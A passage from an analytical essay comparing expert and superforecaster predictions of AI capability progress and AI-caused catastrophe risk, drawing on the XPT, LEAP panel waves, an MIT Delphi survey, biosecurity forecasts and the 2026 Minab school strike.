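Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecasts missed by even more. He says he erred partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

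Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had some reason to notice underestimates because he had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Other reviews are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the result. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Respondents were forecasting a much nearer date than the XPT's participants had been in 2022, so a small error in the rate of progress had less time to grow.

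The AI 2027 scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

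Todd's review supports the sceptics most strongly on the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. So the people who underestimated AI's abilities were much better at judging how slowly those abilities would change the world. This fits the superforecasters' belief that harm would come well after capability. It is less reassuring about a weapon or a disease, because one group with a capable AI could do enormous damage before AI had any effect on GDP.

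The mathematics result also bears on FRI's 2023 follow-up, in which participants considered how such a success would change their estimates of existential risk. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By the sceptics' own account, even a confirmed solution should hardly change their forecasts. They had thought such a solution twice as likely as the concerned group did, so their low estimates of risk didn't depend on expecting AI to be bad at mathematics.

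### Does a distant deadline loosen judgment?

The journal article on the XPT, by Karger and colleagues, contains a less flattering explanation of why forecasters put so much more risk in later decades. People may confirm their existing views more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. This would help explain why the two sides failed to persuade each other, which would be puzzling among Bayesian agents. Such agents revise their probabilities by the right amount for each new piece of evidence, so they should move closer together as they share what they know.

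Strong believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts, and they overestimated other people's. Both patterns fit this account. But the first would also appear if the believers sincerely thought the danger depended on a technology nobody had built yet, so we can't use it to choose between the two explanations.

The second pattern supports the feedback account less than it first seems to. FRI paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts, and it could score those predictions without waiting for 2100. The believers misjudged their colleagues even though feedback would come soon and money was at stake. They probably assumed that others thought more like them, an error that sincere and careful people can also make. And if distant deadlines do make judgment less careful, they should affect sceptics too, since someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% won't soon be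 proved wrong either.

Whether long-range forecasts are more extreme also depends on how the difference is measured. With later deadlines, the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio. This doesn't contradict the finding by Karger and colleagues, because the believers they describe are a different group from the AI experts as a whole. But a test of their explanation has to specify in advance what counts as extreme.

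The accuracy study slightly supports the technology account. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to rapid AI progress within three years and to catastrophe in later decades, and their forecasts of progress turned out to be more accurate. If they had been exaggerating only where nobody could check them, they would have had no reason to differ from the superforecasters on the short-range questions. But the study compares groups, and the result may not hold for the most worried individuals.

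A better test would be to ask the same people again several years later. The AI experts' medians imply an annual hazard of about 0.044% up to 2030 and 0.24% from 2031 to 2050. Suppose FRI asked them at the end of 2026 about the eight years to the end of 2034. If the danger depends on technology and their views haven't changed, they should answer about 1.1%, the total for four years at the lower rate and four at the higher. If they give low figures whenever the deadline is near, they should again answer about 0.35%, because the apparently safe period would have moved forward. Faster AI progress should raise the 1.1% figure, so an answer that stayed near 0.35% would be strong evidence for the feedback account. The XPT can't provide this comparison because its participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022.

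The tournament's existing data could provide a weaker test. If risk depends on technology, each person's forecast should rise around the time they expect AGI, so someone who expects it in 2035 should see danger earlier than someone who expects it in 2070. If distance from feedback matters more, forecasts should rise at similar dates regardless of when people expect AGI. However, too few people answered the question about Bostrom for a firm comparison.

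To separate the explanations more directly, researchers could tell a random half of a group that a panel would publicly review the reasoning behind their 2100 forecasts within a year. Both halves would have the same beliefs about technology on average, so if the half told about the review gave less extreme answers, expecting to be checked would be at least part of the explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has two more chances to connect accuracy with beliefs about risk. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the LEAP members who forecast AI progress best and see what they believe about other topics. The next wave of XPT questions, due in 2030, includes labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy, which measure AI's effects on the world more directly than test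 scores do. That wave will also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. If the most worried participants are accurate over that period, it will be harder to argue that their judgment becomes less reliable for more distant dates.

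## Forecasts from 2026 for slow and rapid AI progress

In May and June 2026, more than three years after the XPT closed, FRI asked a new group about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold and three deadlines. This time it asked for separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The answers show how much forecasters think the speed of progress affects the risk, which can only be inferred indirectly from the XPT's medians.

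### The panel

The new group was the LEAP panel, which FRI plans to keep surveying until 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The XPT's experts had applied to spend months debating existential risk, whereas FRI sought out experts for LEAP. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), FRI drew up lists of the most-cited authors in AI and in the economics of technology, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks, and then sent invitations. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists had completed a survey by November 2025. FRI gives extra weight to the kinds of people who responded least often, but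 no weighting can correct for experts who declined because of their views on AI.

LEAP's forecasters also answer faster than the XPT's did. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey, or about seven minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent about twice as long.

### Three speeds of progress

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used equivalent scenarios in a separate survey, and the table draws on that paper's summaries.

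| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do | Help in any home or factory |

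The slow scenario therefore still involves substantial progress. Some critics of the survey thought it too ambitious for 2030, especially its household robots, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Forecasters have to choose the scenario that fits best overall, so a world with superb software but clumsy robots could be classed under any of the three.

### The risk at each speed

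The Forecasting Research Institute asked the catastrophe question in LEAP's Wave 9 survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for slow progress as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and for rapid progress as 1%, 5% and 10%. The next table shows the time profiles calculated from these medians, counting four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

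| | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 74.5 years | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| **Slow progress** | | | |
| Interval probability | 0.08% | 0.92% | 1% |
| Share of total risk | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Annual hazard | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| **Rapid progress** | | | |
| Interval probability | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Share of total risk | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Annual hazard | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

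Rapid progress increases the forecast risk more than twelvefold by 2030 and roughly fivefold by 2050 and 2100. FRI uses the fivefold figure to summarize the overall effect. If progress is slow, the forecasts put the annual risk up to 2030 somewhat below the average for the century, with a peak between 2031 and 2050. If progress is rapid, they put the annual risk up to 2030 at about one and a half times the average. Both groups in the XPT, by contrast, had forecast a below-average annual risk for the years before 2031.

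The hazard under rapid progress stays level after 2030, although one would expect it to rise. The scenario requires AI to surpass people only by the end of that year, so for most of the first period AI would be weaker than in the 2030s. Perhaps the experts thought people would be least prepared at the beginning. Rounding could also explain the level hazard, since people often answer 1%, 5% or 10% when they are unsure. If the median for 2030 had been 0.5%, the hazard would have been 0.11% a year at first and would then have doubled.

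For slow progress, the 2026 experts' forecasts of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 are close to the XPT superforecasters' 0.73% and 2.13%. For rapid progress, their forecasts of 5% and 10% are close to the XPT experts' 5% and 12%. The same experts' long-range forecasts for slow and rapid progress therefore differ almost as much as the two XPT groups' forecasts did in 2022.

This resemblance might mean that those groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would progress. But differences in their AGI dates accounted for less than a tenth of their disagreement about 2100, in a calculation that considered only whether AGI would exist by a given year. LEAP's experts evidently thought either that AI would be more dangerous for decades if it became powerful early, or that slow progress up to 2030 would suggest it may never become very powerful. In either case, expectations about speed could explain more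 of the 2022 gap than the AGI dates suggest. The resemblance may also be a coincidence, because LEAP's experts could be less worried than the XPT's were.

FRI's account of Wave 9 doesn't include superforecaster medians for this question, the number of respondents or figures for moderate progress, so it doesn't show whether the 35-fold disagreement over 2030 still exists. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts to a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, but someone can expect serious accidents and still doubt that AI will kill 800 million people.

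Panellists also forecast the risk of catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves 5% for other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI with slow progress is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves almost 5% for other causes. So the experts seem to have thought that faster progress would raise the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes, though medians of ratios allow only a rough calculation.

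Respondents disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main alternatives as serious risks in their own right. The first group would presumably blame AI for a war or plague that the second would attribute to another cause, so part of the spread in the AI forecasts may come from differences in how respondents classify the same event.

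### Less time to adapt

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one grew that large, as the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up had.

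The two arguments conflict when progress is rapid. A warning helps only if people have time to respond before something worse happens, and AI that does years of research in months would shorten that time. This may be one reason the experts' estimate for rapid progress is so much higher by 2030, since the warning and the catastrophe would both have to happen within four and a half years.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought that companies' own restraint would make government action less necessary,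 and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension shows that a government can act against a particular model without waiting for mass deaths, which slightly favours the forecasters who expected protective rules. It doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. An export control also does little about accidents or misuse within the US.

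Much of the harm that experts feared from rapid progress would fall outside the definition of AI catastrophe. If progress was rapid, they saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is several times the chance they gave of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050.

### Large risks and modest growth

The speed of AI progress made much less difference to economic forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the median forecast with rapid progress was only 3.5%. The economists cited the time businesses need to adopt new technology, shortages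 of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

Forecast growth is about two-thirds higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, while LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe twelve times higher. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, but the forecasts are compatible, because AI could cause a catastrophe before most firms had adopted it.

In the economic survey, disagreement about the speed of AI progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Disagreement about growth at a given speed accounted for 16%, and nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Nobody has published such a breakdown for forecasts of catastrophe. If they work the same way, learning how fast AI advances would do little to narrow them, but a tiny risk of disaster may depend on speed far more than ordinary growth does.

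One superforecaster who took part in both the XPT and the economic survey objects to separating the two questions. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the forecaster argues that sufficiently capable AI would change how fast the economy adopts it, because people could found new companies staffed mostly by AI. On this view, moderate progress would lag rapid progress by a couple of years, and machines would replace most human labour in the 2030s either way. The forecaster expected growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, whereas the superforecasters as a group expected about 2.5%. The forecaster also suspects that the AI company employees who agreed to take part were those who expected the least change, since FRI had listed about 2,200 industry professionals and only 30 completed the survey.

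### An overall figure for 2030

The XPT's figures covered every possible speed of progress at once. To get a comparable figure for 2026, one has to multiply the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and add the results:

overall risk = P(slow) × 0.08% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 1%

Here m is the unknown risk by 2030 with moderate progress, which presumably lies between 0.08% and 1%. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, experts on average gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The overall risk is 0.29% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 0.74% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. If m is the geometric mean of the two extremes, about 0.28%, the overall risk is 0.39%.

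The 23% and 28% are forecasts of the share of LEAP panellists who would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened. FRI first reported them as the probability of each scenario, then corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

Two forecasters can give almost the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first thinks it has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. The second thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, so he would answer about 23%. Many respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the average mixes answers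 to different questions.

FRI defends asking about the panel's future verdict on the grounds that it can score the answers. That is a fair reason to ask, but it doesn't make a predicted share of votes a probability. The estimate for 2030 is not very sensitive to this problem. Lowering the chance of rapid progress to 10% and adding the difference to moderate progress reduces the bottom of the range from 0.29% to 0.17%, while raising the chance to 30% increases it to 0.36%. The missing figure for moderate progress affects the estimate more than either change.

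The economic survey is a useful check because its respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, although the panel could be wrong. The table applies the LEAP experts' risk figures to several sets of weights.

| Weights from | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 0.29–0.74% |
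| Economists, 2025–26 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.21–0.64% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 0.20–0.59% |
| The superforecaster who expects 32% growth | 3% | 48% | 49% | 0.53–0.97% |

Even a forecaster who is nearly certain that progress won't be slow ends up with a risk below 1%. Another weakness of the calculation is that it combines average weights with median risks. If the people who expect rapid progress also think it especially dangerous, the panel's average risk forecast would be higher than any of these ranges suggests.

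The XPT's AI experts gave 0.35% for 2030, which falls inside the new range of 0.29% to 0.74%. But their forecast covered about eight years, while the new forecasts cover four and a half. The average annual hazard has risen from 0.044% to between 0.065% and 0.16%, which is about 1.5 to almost 4 times as high. Part of that increase may not reflect a change of mind, because someone who expected nearly all of the 0.35% to fall in the second half of the period would already have put the annual hazard for the remaining years at about 0.08%.

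The panels also differ, and LEAP's seems less worried. The same weights give an overall risk of 1.9% to 3.9% by 2050 and 3.8% to 7.8% by 2100, below the XPT experts' 5% and 12%. Yet LEAP's experts put 8% to 10% of the century's risk before 2031, while the XPT's experts put 3% there, though their forecasts covered nearly twice as many years before that date. A less worried panel would give lower figures at every date, so the change of panel alone does not easily explain the shift towards the near term. The rapid-progress figure of 1% for 2030 is no higher than the risk that the XPT superforecasters' medians imply if AGI arrives by then. The 2026 experts therefore seem to place more of the risk in the near term without thinking powerful AI any deadlier than those superforecasters did.

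### AGI dates and the upward revision

LEAP's previous survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A majority of the panel would decide whether a system met this definition.

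Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), passing 50% in the late 2050s.

In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and AI experts expected it in 2046. The definitions and panels have changed since then, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect powerful AI later than experts do. Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explained perhaps a third to a half of the 35-fold disagreement about the risk by 2030, so that disagreement may well be smaller now.

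These dates are hard to reconcile with the experts' weights for rapid progress. Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% overall. AI that surpasses people in most mental and physical work is at least as demanding, so a 23% chance of it by 2030 makes little sense. Two things may explain part of the mismatch: averages tend to exceed medians for small probabilities, and a world can fit the rapid scenario best without meeting all of it. Even so, the comparison suggests that the experts' real probability of rapid progress was below 23%.

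Average forecasts of AI's impact have nevertheless risen since 2025. LEAP asked twice how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale from 1 to 10, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Most people's answers hardly changed, though about 15% raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Because the question was about impact, the change doesn't show that anybody now expects AGI sooner.

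### A forecast overtaken within months

Wave 8 also asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, which METR measures by how long the tasks take a skilled human. This time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Both medians were less than half an hour above that result, so they implied little further progress in the remaining seven months.

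Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Those figures are for tasks that AI completes half the time, so they can't be compared directly with the forecasts. But if the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

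The software part of the slow scenario, in which AI can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a day, therefore looks nearly met four years early. This is a reason to put less weight on slow progress than the panel did, though the scenarios also depend on research and robots. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds about 0.09 percentage points to the overall risk by 2030. Someone who accepts the experts' view of the danger and is certain of rapid progress would put the risk at 1%, about two and a half times the middle estimate of 0.39%. A higher estimate would require believing that rapid progress is more dangerous than the median LEAP expert thinks.

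## Forecasts of smaller AI disasters in the next five to ten years

The forecasts are very different when the threshold is 50 deaths instead of 800 million. In Wave 9, the survey that covered AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked LEAP's panellists about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters saw a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these chances by each group's probability for 2050 gives a rough forecast for each date.

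| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The first two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying medians, which can mislead just as subtracting them can. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a disaster by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 95%, and expect 25%, 10% and 60% of that risk, respectively, to fall by 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But the forecasters' own figures for 2031 are 7.5%, 6.2% and 57%, so their median is 7.5%. The error disappears if the people who think a disaster more likely also expect it sooner. Anyone who sees a high risk in every year will tend to believe both, so the figures in the table are probably not far off.

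### A nearly constant yearly risk

The dates are close to what a constant annual hazard would produce. A hazard of 4% a year from mid-2026 adds up to a risk of about 62% by the end of 2050, half of which is reached by late 2035. The equivalent hazard for the superforecasters is about 5%. With a constant hazard, a quarter of the risk by 2050 would be reached in 2030 rather than 2031, so the panellists expected the danger to grow slightly at first.

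The next table compares this with the forecasts of AI catastrophe. For each forecast, it shows what share of the risk up to 2050 falls in the first few years, and what share of the time up to 2050 those years make up.

| | Period | Share of the time to 2050 | Share of the risk to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| XPT superforecasters | 2023–2030 | 29% | 1% |
| XPT AI experts | 2023–2030 | 29% | 7% |
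| LEAP experts, slow progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 18% | 8% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 18% | 20% |
| **50 deaths or $100 billion** | | | |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | Mid-2026 to 2031 | 22% | 25% |

With the lower threshold, the near term's share of the risk is roughly proportional to its length. The XPT's superforecasters spread the risk of nuclear war in a similar way, probably because nuclear weapons and AI systems that could contribute to 50 deaths both already exist. The experts spread the risk of AI catastrophe this evenly only when they assumed rapid progress, which would bring powerful AI by 2030.

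### Why the superforecasters were the more worried group

In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a small fraction of the probability that its experts did. On the smaller disaster, LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than its experts. These results are compatible, partly because the thresholds are so far apart: 800 million deaths is 16 million times 50. If the 70% for the smaller disaster and the 0.73% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for a catastrophe by 2050 lie on one smooth curve, every tenfold increase in the death toll only halves the expected number of events. This comparison is rough, because the forecasts came from different people four years apart and damage alone can satisfy the LEAP question. But it shows that a forecaster can give both answers without assuming that small disasters hardly ever grow.

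Doubts about AGI helped to keep the superforecasters' 2030 catastrophe figure so low, but they matter much less here. A faulty controller at a chemical plant could kill 50 people without having general intelligence. One of the sceptics' main reasons for doubting a catastrophe is that people would react to an early disaster in time to prevent a far worse one, and this reasoning assumes that the early disaster happens. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

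The sceptics in FRI's 2023 follow-up gave only a 3% chance by 2030 to a "warning shot" with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. But FRI had picked them for their low forecasts of extinction, and the LEAP question uses different thresholds of $100 billion for damage and 50 for deaths. Superforecasters may think the LEAP event likely because its death threshold is so low. The eight-point gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is small enough that a different sample might reverse it.

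A cyberattack could more easily meet the damage threshold than the death threshold, but $100 billion is a lot of damage for a single event. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in all of 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even with rapid progress, experts gave only a one-in-four chance that a full year's reported losses would reach $93 billion by then. Many victims never report their losses, so the true totals are presumably higher.

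The public gave the smaller disaster half the probability that the superforecasters did. Yet in FRI's earlier survey, the public's median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about five times that of the XPT superforecasters. The surveys had different samples and deadlines, but the public's answers seem to depend much less on the size of the disaster than the superforecasters' do.

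### Eighteen risks with a one-in-ten chance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) gives much more alarming figures for the next five years. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

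For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When participants assumed that practical, cost-effective measures were taken, both averages fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

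These figures are up to 2,000 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for AI catastrophe by 2030, but they are for quite different outcomes. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved $100 billion of financial losses, a power failure across several countries, a global collapse of democracy or privacy, or more than a million deaths. The XPT's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told participants to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion was enough even if nobody died.

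These surveys don't all use the same exchange rate between money and lives. The LEAP question equates $100 billion in damage with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death, while the MIT scale equates it with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. A disaster that just met LEAP's damage threshold would therefore be catastrophic on the MIT scale, but one that just met LEAP's death threshold would be only "substantial" harm, two levels below catastrophe.

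Some participants also counted ordinary losses over several years. One wrote that cyberattacks already did more damage each year than the catastrophic level, which this participant put at $20 billion a year, evidently by dividing $100 billion by five. Another made the same calculation for scams that use AI. By this reasoning, a "catastrophe" by 2030 required only that existing crime continue. Saeri and colleagues had noticed the problem in testing and raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

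Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) calls the catastrophic outcome "an event", which suggests a single disaster, but participants estimated the level of harm from each risk over five years. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, announced at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Readers who miss the "or" could take this as the chance of a million deaths, which participants were not asked to estimate separately.

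The forecasts are also harder to compare because Saeri and colleagues report means, while FRI mostly reports medians. The study had 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks. If 12 of them had been certain of a catastrophe because cybercrime was already so costly, and the other 72 had given 8%, the mean would have been 21% and the median 8%. The published interval of 15.1% to 27.5% measures how much the mean might vary between samples, not whether the experts meant the same thing.

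Combining the 18 risks into one probability would also be a mistake. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

The XPT forecasts also did not assume that governments would take no new measures. For these reasons, no simple adjustment can convert one study's numbers into the other's. Saeri and colleagues call the comparison difficult and expect the XPT's stricter definition to produce lower estimates. They find their results broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those from forecasting platforms, but the example they cite is a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is weak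 support for any forecast of a million deaths.

### How much weight the panel deserves

The MIT panel is large, and 79% of its members completed all three rounds. Participants could spread their probability over five levels of harm, which is better than having to choose one, because an expert can think moderate harm is likely and still leave some chance of catastrophe. Their written reasons are especially useful, since without them nobody could tell that some participants were counting existing crime.

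The participants, though, are largely untested as forecasters, because the researchers chose them for their expertise in AI risk rather than for a record of accurate prediction. They recruited participants through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public form where anyone could volunteer. Of the people invited directly or through nominations, 20% took part. Those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to respond, which would have raised the figures. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have raised the figures further if people tend to worry most about their own subjects.

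This also made some of the groups small. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical measures, but only 34 participants claimed expertise in it. The order changed when all 272 could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their expertise because those were familiar, or because the severity scale missed something they cared about.

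They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many of the frameworks governments use to manage risk. That argument would be strong if the 10% referred to a million deaths, but it is much weaker if a good part of it refers to fraud and cyberattacks continuing at their present level, because societies already reluctantly tolerate those losses.

### Epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths

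A survey about one cause and one death toll avoids most of these problems. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The 0.3% includes epidemics that people cause without AI, so only the increase reflects AI's contribution.

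If these yearly risks stayed constant for five years, they would add up to about 1.5% and 7%. Both are far below the MIT panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though they use a death threshold ten times lower. The MIT category also covers dangers other than epidemics, so the panel didn't necessarily exaggerate. The gap suggests that much of the 21% came from other weapons, financial losses or a more worried group of experts.

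An OpenAI model had matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most respondents expected. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk for 2028 had risen to about 1.5%. Yet in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar event, and the median was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after a trial found that AI had given novices no significant help with laboratory work. The second survey had different respondents and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be five times as high", because people may judge the risk differently once AI can do it.

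### The strike on a school in Minab

A participant in the MIT study asked whether "harm" meant all the harm connected with an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The participant gave the example of a statistical formula for kidney function that underestimates how ill some patients are, so they miss out on transplants. Whether the formula causes their deaths depends on what doctors would have used instead. The same question applies to a much larger loss of life that may already qualify as an AI disaster.

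On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. That is more than three times LEAP's threshold, so the strike would be the kind of event FRI asked about if AI drove it.

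The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late October. Members of Congress had demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) summarizes their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a post in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, though the post's headline mentions only AI.

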